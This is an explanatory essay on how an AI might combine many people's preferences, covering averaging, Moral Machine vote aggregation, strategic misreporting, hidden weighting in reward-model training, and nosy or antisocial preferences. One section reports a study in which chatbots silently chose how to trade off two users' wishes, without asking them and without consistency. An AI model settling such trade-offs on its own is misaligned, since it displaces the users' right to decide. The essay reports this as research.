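An AI could average the shares people ask for instead of adding their utilities. If eighty people ask for 100% farming and twenty ask for none, the average is 80%, even in the linear version. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) compares this method with majority voting. In its example, a public must divide school funds between Arabic and Hebrew schools, and each person cares about only one kind. Majority voting funds only one kind of school, although both communities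 pay the taxes. Some tax systems already work by averaging. In Ontario and Saskatchewan, households could choose whether their property taxes went to the public or the separate school board, so the overall division was an average of their choices, weighted by how much tax each paid. The method works only when the outcome comes in degrees, as a school budget does, so an AI couldn't use it to decide whether a driverless car should swerve or go straight.

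### A minority that cares more

The best argument that a weighted sum protects minorities is that, unlike a head count, it reflects how much people care. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) point out in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* that if 51% of voters agree with each other in every round, choosing the most popular option gives them every decision.

Suppose the twenty regard the land as sacred, while the eighty would enjoy slightly cheaper food. Moving from all wilderness to all farming raises utility by 0.1 for each of the eighty and lowers it by 1 for each of the twenty. The eighty gain 8 in total and the twenty lose 20, so the AI keeps the wilderness, although farming would win a vote by 80 to 20. Few people would call that a mistake. With logarithmic utilities scaled in the same way, the AI would keep about 71% of the land as wilderness and farm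 the rest.

For this to work, the AI needs a measure of intensity that it can compare between people, and the obvious ways of making scales comparable can remove the differences in intensity. Range normalisation, for example, stretches everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1. If the land is the only thing at stake, the eighty then outweigh the twenty by 80 to 20, as they would in a head count. The difference in intensity survives only if the scales also cover other things that people care about. The land might then take up 5% of an A-supporter's scale and 50% of a B-supporter's, so the twenty would win by 10 to 4.

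The result also depends on people answering honestly. Each of the eighty could raise the total for farming by claiming to care as much as the twenty do. If only fourteen of them did so, that total would rise to 20.6 and the wilderness would be lost. If everyone claimed the maximum, the AI would again be weighting everyone equally. A scale that covers many decisions discourages exaggeration, because someone who claims that the land is half of everything they care about has only half the scale left for other decisions.

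### The Moral Machine and the average vector

Researchers have proposed averaging for a decision that can't be split. Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups the car should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18 million of these choices, made by 1.3 million people, to build a system that could decide on the public's behalf. They meant it only for cases where every technical solution had failed and the law did not settle the matter.

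Noothigattu and colleagues described each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many were children, doctors or dogs. They then estimated a preference vector for each visitor, which is a list of numbers for how much each feature counts for or against an outcome. Multiplying each feature by its number and adding the results gives that visitor's score for the outcome. Because a car in an emergency can't run 1.3 million models in time, they averaged the vectors in advance. An outcome's score under the average vector equals the average of all the visitors' scores, so this is a weighted sum with equal weights.

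The average vector and a Borda count of rankings sampled from the individual models gave the same outcome in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. With only two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so the 98.2% shows that the average vector's choice nearly always matched the majority's. It doesn't measure how often any particular minority got the outcome it preferred.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines that question in a simple model. The population consists of a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same preference vector. We can picture the two vectors as arrows of equal length. Only the direction of the combined arrow matters, since doubling all the scores wouldn't change which outcome comes first. In the model, the difference between the two outcomes in a dilemma is equally likely to point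 in any direction, so the groups disagree about a fraction of dilemmas equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180°. They disagree half the time when the arrows are at 90° and every time when the arrows are opposite.

A minority of 30% might have an arrow at 90° to the majority's. For instance, the majority might care only about how many people the car saves, and the minority only about whether those people were obeying the law. The average arrow puts 0.7 on numbers and 0.3 on legality, and lies about 23° from the majority's. In a dispute, one outcome is better on numbers and the other on legality, and the minority wins if the difference in legality is more than 7/3 times the difference in numbers, in the model's units. The minority's share of disputes is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups. It therefore wins 23/90,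 or about 26%, which is less than its 30% share of the population even though everyone has told the truth and has equal weight.

The shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. At 150°, most of the minority's arrow points against the majority's. This backward part shortens the combined arrow, and only the sideways part turns it. The combined arrow has a forward part of 0.7 − 0.26 = 0.44 and a sideways part of 0.15, which puts it about 19° from the majority's. The minority wins 19/150 of the disputes, or about 12.5%.

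| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Disputes a 30% minority wins | All dilemmas decided as the minority would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 88% |
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% | 76% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 63% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% | 47% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A defender of the sum could reply that these numbers are fine. When the arrows are opposite, both groups have the same amount at stake in every dispute, so seventy people should beat thirty each time. At smaller angles, the minority wins the disputes in which it has much more at stake than the majority, which is the protection the sum was meant to provide. This describes the rule accurately, but whether the rule is acceptable depends on whether the number of earlier defeats should matter. A car that follows a fixed average vector treats the thousandth dilemma exactly like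 the first, even if the same people lost all the others. The linear version of the land example works the same way, with hectares in place of dilemmas.

The shortfall comes from how the arrows are averaged, and a different average removes it. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes the angular mean, the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows. With two groups, it lies 30% of the way round from the majority's arrow to that of a 30% minority. If the arrows are 150° apart, the angular mean is 45° from the majority's, and the minority wins exactly 30% of disputes. Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, a group with a given share of the population agrees with the angular mean on at least that share of all comparisons between options, if the options are spread evenly in every direction. This is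 an easier test than winning a fair share of disputes, because it includes comparisons on which everybody agrees. Even under the ordinary average, a 30% minority at 90° passes, with 63%, though one at 150° fails, with 27%.

### When people misreport their preferences

The analysis so far assumes that every group reports its preferences truthfully. When Feffer and colleagues let each group report whatever vector serves it best, the minority does worse.

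Suppose again that the majority cares only about numbers and that the minority, with 30% of the population, cares only about legality. The majority can report an arrow tilted about 25° from its true preference, away from the minority's arrow. The part of the reported arrow that points directly against the minority's has length 3/7, which the majority's 70% share reduces to 0.3, exactly enough to cancel the minority's contribution. The combined arrow then points where the majority wants it. To achieve this, people who care only about numbers would pretend to prefer saving jaywalkers to saving people who cross legally. Because the majority's arrow counts for more, the majority can find such a report whatever the minority says. The minority can't do the same, because it can turn the combined arrow at most about 25° away from the one the majority reports.

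A minority can sometimes gain influence by understating its disagreement with the majority. If the majority reports truthfully, the minority turns the combined arrow furthest by reporting an arrow at about 115° to the majority's. If the minority's true arrow is at 90°, it should therefore overstate its disagreement, which raises its share of disputes from 26% to 28%. If its true arrow is at 150°, it should understate its disagreement, which raises its share from 12.5% to 17% because less of its influence goes into pushing directly against the majority.

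The majority can then respond to the new report, and the minority to that response. The process settles only at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports where neither group could do better by changing its own. At any equilibrium the majority wins every dispute, because if it were losing any, it could change its report and win them.

Sometimes the groups never settle on a pair of reports. Suppose the minority pulls the combined arrow to the right, and the majority shifts its report left to cancel this. If the groups' true arrows are nearly opposite, the minority's goal is almost directly behind the majority's, and once the majority has shifted left, the shorter way round to the minority's goal is also to the left. The minority then pulls left, the majority has to shift right, and the cycle repeats. This happens when the true arrows are at least about 155° apart for a minority of 30%, and at least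 about 125° apart for a minority of 45%, which can pull harder. What an AI learned from such reports would depend on when the designer stopped collecting them.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that nobody has to organise this, because each person who knows the sizes of the groups and the direction of the combined arrow has the same reason to misreport as the group does. But that is a lot for an individual to know, and one answer among 1.3 million hardly changes an average. Visitors to Moral Machine also had little reason to lie, since the website was set up to study how people judge such cases. A political party or company that could advise many people on how to answer would have both the information and the motive.

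The damage also depends on how far people can exaggerate. In Renault and Trannoy's model of averaged requests, nobody can ask for less than 0% or more than 100%, and almost everyone who votes strategically asks for one or the other. Suppose the eighty want 60% of the land for farming and the twenty want none. If everyone asks honestly, the average is 48%, but the eighty can get exactly 60% by asking for 75%, so the twenty have no effect on the result. If the eighty want 90%, they will all ask for 100% but get only 80%. That leaves the minority 20% of the land, twice what it would have under majority voting. Averaging requests therefore protects a minority best when the majority wants to leave it very little. The arrows in the Moral Machine model have no such limit, so the majority can always exaggerate enough to get the result it wants.

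Other rules can remove or reduce people's reasons to lie. Feffer and colleagues note that following the vector of one person chosen at random would leave no one with a reason to lie and would give the minority its exact share on average. Taking the median of each number in the vectors, they note, would also keep people honest, but the majority would win every dispute. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a median to limit what people can gain by misreporting when their judgments train an AI.

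### Beyond two uniform groups

The figures of 26% and 12.5% depend on the model's simplifications. Real dilemmas don't differ equally in every direction. If most disputes set a large difference in legality against a small difference in numbers, the 30% who care about legality would win most of them, but they would win almost none if the differences were usually the other way round.

The assumption that everyone outside the minority agrees matters at least as much, because a group's influence over an average depends on how united its opponents are as well as on its size. Suppose the other 70% split into two equal camps with opposite arrows, both at right angles to the minority's. The two camps cancel out, and the average vector points exactly where the minority wants.

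Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any continuous spread of options, the ordinary average can still, in the worst case, leave a group in permanent disagreement with the result. The proof requires only a majority and a minority whose preferences point in opposite directions, because the average then points exactly in the majority's direction.

Real people are mostly not that far apart on the Moral Machine. Among the 137 voters whose vectors Baharav and colleagues compared, the average angle between two people was 21°. The ordinary average and the angular mean were 0.03° apart, and everyone got far more than a proportional share of agreement. At 21°, a minority of 30% in the two-group model would win 29.8% of disputes. The vectors were further apart in data on who should receive donated kidneys, with an average angle of 57° and a maximum of 147°, but the rules still performed almost identically.

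The rules gave different results once Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features on which people disagreed most, which raised the average angle between Moral Machine voters to 80°. One voter in 137 is entitled to agree with the result on at least 1/137 of the comparisons. The worst-off voter got 0.4 times that share under the ordinary average and 1.9 times under the angular mean. The test is artificial, but it resembles what happens when an AI has to decide only the questions that people are still arguing about.

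Chandak and colleagues found a similar pattern between countries. They fitted one model of moral preferences to the Moral Machine answers from each of 197 countries, and a combined model to 100 answers from every country. Options drawn at random produced little disagreement, so they generated 100 rounds of options chosen to divide the countries. They then compared the combined model's choices with the results of several voting rules that gave each country's model one vote. The combined model picked the option with the most votes in 84% of rounds. Its choices matched less often with those of rules designed to give each bloc of countries a proportional share of the decisions, and those rules spread satisfaction much more evenly. Although the combined model was trained on equal numbers of answers from every country, it mostly chose what the largest bloc preferred instead of blending the countries'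 views in proportion.

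## The weights hidden in training from human feedback

Chandak and colleagues fitted their combined model to people's choices between two outcomes. Developers similarly train chatbots on people's choices between two answers, but nobody writes down how much each person counts. Those weights depend on technical decisions about which answers people compare, how to fit scores to their choices, and what to do when they disagree.

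### From comparisons to behaviour

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators pick the better of two answers to a prompt. The developer fits the reward model to their choices by giving each answer a score *r* and assuming that

probability of choosing answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*kr*),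 where *r* is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger *k* means the developer pushes harder towards high scores.

The developer fits the scores as if disagreement among annotators were noise. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the first answer, it scores 1 point higher than the second. The gap is the same whether all 100 lean towards the first answer but sometimes choose the second by mistake, or 73 would always choose the first and 27 never would.

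### Which answers score highest

With unlimited comparisons and freedom to give each answer any reward, this procedure ranks answers by their Borda scores, where an answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. At the best fit, the formula's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual rate, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo published the underlying equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to chatbots.

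Suppose a user asks what happens after death, and 100 annotators compare a secular answer, a religious answer and a list of what different traditions believe. Fifty-two rank them secular, list, religious. Thirty rank them religious, list, secular. The other eighteen rank them list, religious, secular.

| Answer | First choices | Preferred to secular | Preferred to religious | Preferred to list | Borda score |
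|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 52 | – | 52 | 52 | 0.52 |
| Religious | 30 | 48 | – | 30 | 0.39 |
| List | 18 | 48 | 70 | – | 0.59 |

The list wins, despite having the fewest first choices, because nobody ranks it last. The religious answer comes last even though thirty people rank it first. Halpern and colleagues say this rewards broad acceptability over deep support, and note the classic complaint that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. A list may well be the best single answer to this question. But the scores would be the same if the thirty urgently needed the answer they ranked first and the others hardly cared.

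The last step of training can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. Fitting the formula to this table puts the list 0.19 points above the secular answer, and the religious answer 0.35 points below the secular one. If the chatbot gave each answer a third of the time before this step and *k* is 1, it will then give the list 42% of the time, the secular answer 34% and the religious answer 24%. If *k* is 10, the figures are 87%, 13% and 0.4%, so the religious answer almost disappears even though it is the favourite of thirty people in a hundred. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives early evidence that standard training makes models' answers less representative of the range of views in a population.

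The result also depends on which answers the developer samples for comparison. Language models often produce many wordings of the same answer. Suppose the annotators see ten wordings of the secular answer and pick at random when comparing two of them. Each wording then has a Borda score of 0.504 and the list has 0.500, so a secular answer wins, although no annotator's preferences have changed. The list had led because of its comparisons with the religious answer, which are now a small part of the total. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone must then decide which answers count as similar.

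Many developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which they may think of as cleaning the data. Halpern and colleagues point out that doing this before fitting the scores replaces Borda with Arthur Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. A majority of 52 then counts as much as a majority of 100. In the example, the secular answer wins two contests, the list one and the religious answer none, so the secular answer now comes first.

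Other developers discard contested items. A small group of PhD students annotated the dataset in *Omni-Reward* (2025), and the researchers removed 15% of the samples because the annotators could not agree on the better output. A reward model trained on the remaining samples still has to score answers to contested questions, so it extrapolates from questions on which those students agreed.

### What a split vote can mean

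Treating disagreement as noise is sometimes right. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split between two answers fits at least three populations. Everyone may be torn and choose inconsistently, half may firmly prefer each answer, or nobody may have a preference but the form makes them pick one. More data would help with the first population, while the second may need different answers for different people. A developer can't identify the population from single, anonymous choices, however many it collects.

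Asking the same person twice helps tell the two populations apart. In the firmly divided population, two different people disagree half the time, but each person gives the same answer both times. In the torn population, one person's two answers differ as often as two people's answers do. The gap between the rate of disagreement across people and the rate within one person therefore measures lasting disagreement. Letting annotators abstain separates people who are torn from people who have no preference, which the gap does not do.

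The few repeated judgments available suggest that noise is a large part of the problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators who judged the same pair of chatbot answers in two sessions preferred the same one 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. These results cover only 75 comparisons, but they are a reason not to treat every dissenting choice as a minority value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people make some of these choices without having any underlying preference.

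### Why comparisons hide intensity

A person can consistently prefer one answer to another while caring little about the difference. Suppose 51 people would each gain 0.1 units of utility if the chatbot gave answer A instead of answer B, and 49 would each lose 1. Choosing A lowers total utility by 43.9. Now suppose the 51 would each gain 1 and the 49 would each lose 0.1. Choosing A then raises the total by 46.1. If people always pick the answer they prefer, A wins by 51 to 49 in both cases, so a developer who sees only one choice per person can't tell whether A is much better or much worse than B.

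Noise in people's choices reveals some information about how strongly they care, because people who care little choose less consistently. In the model that most of this research uses, each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities multiplied by β, which measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With β at 10, a person whose utilities differ by 0.1 chooses the better answer 73% of the time, and one whose utilities differ by 1 does so almost always. The second person has ten times as much at stake, but their choice moves the expected vote only about twice as far from an even split. Once someone is nearly certain to choose an answer, caring more about it has almost no further effect on the vote.

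A weighted sum is meant to protect minorities who care more about an outcome than the majority does, but pooling people's comparisons removes much of that protection. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of whom come from high-income families, whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Most would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. Most students gain slightly, but poorer students lose advice they rely on to judge whether they can afford college.

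Asking for ratings instead of choices doesn't fix this, because people use rating scales differently. When annotators rated the aesthetic quality of images on a five-point scale for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), each annotator's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were ones or fives ranged from 10% to 81%. An annotator who gives mostly ones and fives may feel strongly or may just like using the ends of the scale. The developer still has to choose units for different people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's sum.

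More answers from each person would help too. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population and how common each type is. How long people take to choose may also indicate how much they care.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost because of this missing information. They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and divide the highest average utility that any behaviour could achieve by the average that a training method delivers. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

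If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when it is 5, and 5 when it is 10. The bound rises with β because more reliable choices carry less information about intensity. It holds however many people the developer asks.

An example with β at 10 shows where the loss comes from. About 32% of people get utility 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The other 68% get 0.1 from every answer except A, and nothing from A. The minority almost always chooses A, and the majority rejects it 73% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers are also split evenly. The data therefore don't distinguish A from the other answers, even though its average utility is 0.32 and theirs is 0.07. With a thousand possible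 answers, any method that relies on these data will nearly always choose one of the others, which provides less than a quarter of A's average utility.

Standard reward learning produces more distortion than necessary. When β is large, the distortion is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable amount, and it could be as high as a multiple of β². These figures ignore the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. When the penalty is included, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. A method that trains the chatbot to choose between answers by a suitable lottery achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without the penalty.

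In the exponential case, the majority loses. Most people love answer C, mildly like A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves only B. Nearly all comparisons involving A or B are against C. The majority nearly always picks C, so its mild liking for A barely shows, but the minority picks B over C almost every time. B therefore wins slightly more often than A and gets a higher reward. If the original chatbot hardly ever gave answer C, the penalty keeps it from giving C much more often, and training moves it towards B, which almost nobody wants. The hidden weights can favour a small group as well as a large one, depending on which pairs the annotators saw.

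Asking each person more questions isn't enough unless the developer also changes the rule. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies however many comparisons each person makes, if the rule rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer head to head. Borda has this property, which most voting theorists consider desirable. But an answer that a minority loves and everyone else slightly dislikes can lose every head-to-head contest and still have the highest average utility.

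These are worst cases, and actual losses can be far smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and checked the results against ratings they had held back. When everyone got the same mixture of coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28, so the best fixed mixture for that group would have given its members 28% more. Letting the mixture vary between groups reduced this to 1.08. Coffee is an easy case, since few people object to other coffees as strongly as they might object to other religions.

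### Whose judgments shape the model

Who rates a model's answers affects what it learns. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

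The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that were about 3 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or White participants' instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. Another AI model scored the answers, though it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The effects are modest but consistent, and a company that recruited raters mostly from one group would produce them unintentionally. Balancing the groups would not solve the problem, because people within each group also disagreed widely.

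Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, training on averages by 0.229, training on majority labels by 0.158, and training only on items where all raters agreed by 0.039. The last figure is unsurprising, since that method discards the roughly 85% of items that raters scored differently. The comparison between averages and majority labels is more informative because both reduce several ratings to one. If two people call an answer harmless and a third calls it very toxic, the third rating changes the average but not the majority label. The experiment measured toxicity but did not test whether the dissenting raters preferred the resulting model.

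Comparisons also leave out what people mean by their choices. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied what 1,500 people in 75 countries had written in their own words about how an AI should behave. The respondents were English-speaking online workers who typically wrote a few sentences, so the answers show what came to mind first. A researcher sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. A second coder checked a tenth of them and agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

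Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. Some of the people who asked for it wanted all sides of a question so that they could judge for themselves, others wanted the consensus of experts with sources, and a few wanted facts stated even if they were unpopular. On a disputed question, these people could each choose the answer they considered more truthful and still disagree. A reward model would learn some compromise between their standards that none of them had asked for.

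Other requests conflicted. Among the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% were in favour and 33% against, with the rest mixed. Among the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what it may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Many people also attached conditions that a choice between two finished answers doesn't record, such as that an AI should avoid aggressive language unless a user asks for it.

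People may also choose against their own stated values. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 of the respondents' conversations with chatbots and found twelve answers that made factual claims. Nine of those answers contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how training on people's choices could make a model less truthful even if everyone wants the truth, because people can only reward accuracy they can recognise.

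### When assistants choose the rule themselves

A trained model may later have to combine the preferences of the people using it. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus five options with ratings from pairs of users. In one case, the two users rated option C 1 and 9, and both rated option D 4. C has the higher total, but D is better for the less satisfied user. Du tested 1,200 cases in which choosing the highest total and choosing what is best for the less satisfied user led to different options.

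When the users simply asked for a recommendation, the models picked an option in 93% to 98% of cases without asking how to weigh one user's wishes against the other's. Their choices didn't follow one rule consistently. With randomly generated ratings, GPT picked the option with the higher total rating 95.5% of the time, Qwen 59% and Claude 44%. With real film ratings, GPT's figure fell to 56% and Claude's to 27%. Repeating the same question changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases.

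The models could apply either rule, and made no mistakes when Du told them which to use. When users said they wanted to settle the trade-off themselves, the models almost always explained which rule led to which option and asked them to choose. It is therefore easy to get the models to make the choice of rule explicit, but someone has to ask. Du's cases involved two people with numerical ratings, and the audit does not show whether the models' habits came from human feedback or some other part of training.

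### Where people agree

Defenders of pooling can fairly reply that most requests to a chatbot don't divide people like this. People who want working code or a clear summary want roughly the same thing, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the standard method has succeeded on tasks where annotators largely agree. Even on aesthetic quality, the rankings that annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* produced from pairwise choices correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92.

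There is also a theoretical reason to expect pooling to work in such cases. Brodkey and colleagues prove that their method's distortion for a group approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite answer and training is allowed to move the chatbot all the way to that answer. How strongly people feel then no longer matters, because those who care most want the same answer as everyone else.

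Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This can happen because real reward models compute all scores from the same limited set of features, so they cannot score each answer independently. Raising the preferred answer's score would mean changing how the model treats some feature, which could worsen the fit on many other comparisons. The result violates the Pareto principle, the premise of Harsanyi's theorem that hardly anyone disputes. The proof does not show that such failures are common.

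A larger problem is that annotators may agree with each other but not with the people who will live with the result. If the company behind the college chatbot had surveyed only high-income customers, nearly all of them might have agreed that the chatbot should say less about Pell Grants. A developer who checked the data for disagreement would have found nothing wrong.

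## Unpopular values and which preferences should count

The students who needed Pell Grants wanted something that hardly anyone thinks is wrong. An AI that combines preferences will also have to handle wishes that most people condemn. Some of these may deserve more weight than they would get from simply adding up everyone's preferences, and others may deserve none, so it matters why a value is in the minority.

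An unpopular preference is often just a harmless taste. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) imagines someone who wants pink walls when most people would like them white, and a majority "nosey enough" to insist that everyone sleep on their back. Sen thinks society should leave both choices to the person concerned.

A minority can also hold a moral view that may be right even though most people reject it. Early opposition to slavery is the usual example. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Some would be horrified that federal law had ended slavery everywhere instead of letting the whites in each state vote on it. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. An AI that served the free Americans of 1800 might have protected slavery for as long as the AI ran.

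Suppose an AI judges slavery by adding up utilities, and 95 free citizens each gain 1 unit from it while 5 abolitionists each lose 10. The total is 45, which favors slavery. If the AI also counts 20 enslaved people who each lose 50, the total falls to −955. The result depends far more on whether the AI counts enslaved people than on how much weight it gives abolitionists, so increasing that weight would not have been the obvious remedy. Even with enslaved people counted, a large enough number of beneficiaries could make the total positive again.

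Some victims depend on people with minority views to speak for them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill observe that mistreated groups have often won better treatment through their own protests, strikes and political movements. Chickens can't organise, so they depend on the minority of humans who object to their slaughter. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is probably a moral catastrophe.

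Some people want to hurt someone or control someone else's life. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games, such as money-burning games, in which some players make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. A majority can have such wishes too, and an AI that follows a weighted sum of preferences may then carry them out.

### Nosy preferences

A nosy preference is a preference about how other people live. In an online discussion in 2021, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked what should happen if most people are disgusted by gay sex and want it to happen nowhere. Suppose sixty people in a hundred feel this way, five want to have gay sex, and thirty-five don't mind. If each of the sixty gains 0.1 from a ban and each of the five loses 1, the total gain is 6 and the total loss is 5, so adding up preferences favors the ban, even though each of the five has ten times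 as much at stake as each supporter. Kosoy would rather accept things she disapproves of happening far away than let other people control her own life.

Wei Dai, whose essay had started the discussion, and Kosoy were imagining an AI powerful enough to create conscious copies of people. Kosoy expected it to forbid copying any living person without their consent. Dai asked why the AI would keep to that rule if a large bloc wanted to copy one hated person in order to punish the copy, and only that person and a few others objected. If the punishment took 1,000 units of utility from its victims and gave 0.01 units to each of a million people, the total gain of 10,000 would outweigh the loss.

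A sum gives extra weight to strong feelings, but that does little to protect a single victim. However strongly the victim feels, a large enough crowd of onlookers can outweigh them even if each cares less. The onlookers would probably also deny any malice. Edge distinguishes spite from punishing someone who has broken a social norm, and most people who want to see a hated person suffer would say they want justice.

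### Sen's paradox

A designer might let the AI add up preferences in general but leave each person in charge of a few private matters. Sen proved that even this can conflict with the Pareto principle, under which the AI must follow unanimous preferences. His example concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd. As Econlib explains, Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would read it himself to keep it from Lewd. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and failing that would read it himself. These utilities fit their preferences:

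| Outcome | Prude's utility | Lewd's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Lewd reads it | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nobody reads it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Whether Prude reads a book is his own business, so he should decide between reading it and nobody reading it. He would rather nobody read it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd should likewise decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he would rather read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so the Pareto principle ranks "Prude" above "Lewd". Whichever outcome the AI picks, another ranks above it.

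By Sen's theorem, no aggregation rule can avoid such circles for every possible set of preferences if it obeys the Pareto principle and gives at least two people the final say over one private choice each. A weighted sum avoids the circle because it doesn't give anyone that final say. With equal weights, the AI makes Prude read a book he would rather not read. If it let each man decide for himself, Lewd would read the book and Prude would not, which both men like less than Prude reading it.

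One response, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, applies the Pareto principle only when society chooses a code of rights, and then lets people act freely within that code. Prude and Lewd could also make a deal. A more direct response is to ignore what each man wants the other to read. Prude then wants not to read the book and Lewd wants to read it, so both can have their way. The AI must reject an outcome that both men say they prefer, but many people would accept that in order to leave readers alone.

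### Antisocial and external preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi excludes clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from the weighted sum. He argues that utilitarian duties come from general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of ill will. In his view, a sadist remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is left out of the sum.

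This filter does not exclude altruistic preferences, so an abolitionist's pity for enslaved people would count. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi insists that people have genuine altruistic desires, and gives the example of parents who make sacrifices mainly for their children's happiness rather than their own.

The filter is harder to apply to moral anger. An enslaved man who wants his owner brought to trial may feel resentment, which is on Harsanyi's list, but he also has a just complaint. Someone who wants higher taxes on the rich may be envious, or may think the present distribution unfair, or both. The sixty people who want to ban gay sex might pass the filter, since disgust and religious conviction are not on the list. To sort these cases, the AI would need to identify people's motives and have a rule for which ones to reject. Harsanyi admits he has no such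 rule. He mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, says Nelson gave no clear criterion for it, and leaves the problem for another occasion.

In 1977, Ronald Dworkin proposed filtering preferences by whom they concern, whatever the motives behind them. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises his distinction between personal preferences, about what I do or get, and external preferences, about what other people do or get. Dworkin would ignore external preferences, because counting them is "double counting" and denies people equal consideration.

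Suppose Ann and Bob both need the only dose of a medicine. It is worth 1 to Ann and 1.5 to Bob, who is sicker. Ten neighbours like Ann and would each gain 0.1 from seeing her get it. If the AI adds up these gains, Ann wins by 2 to 1.5, and Bob loses because he is less popular. In one sense the AI has counted nobody twice, since each neighbour has used only their own weight. But Bob's claim to medicine shouldn't depend on how many friends he has, and Dworkin's filter prevents that by leaving out the neighbours' preferences about who gets the dose.

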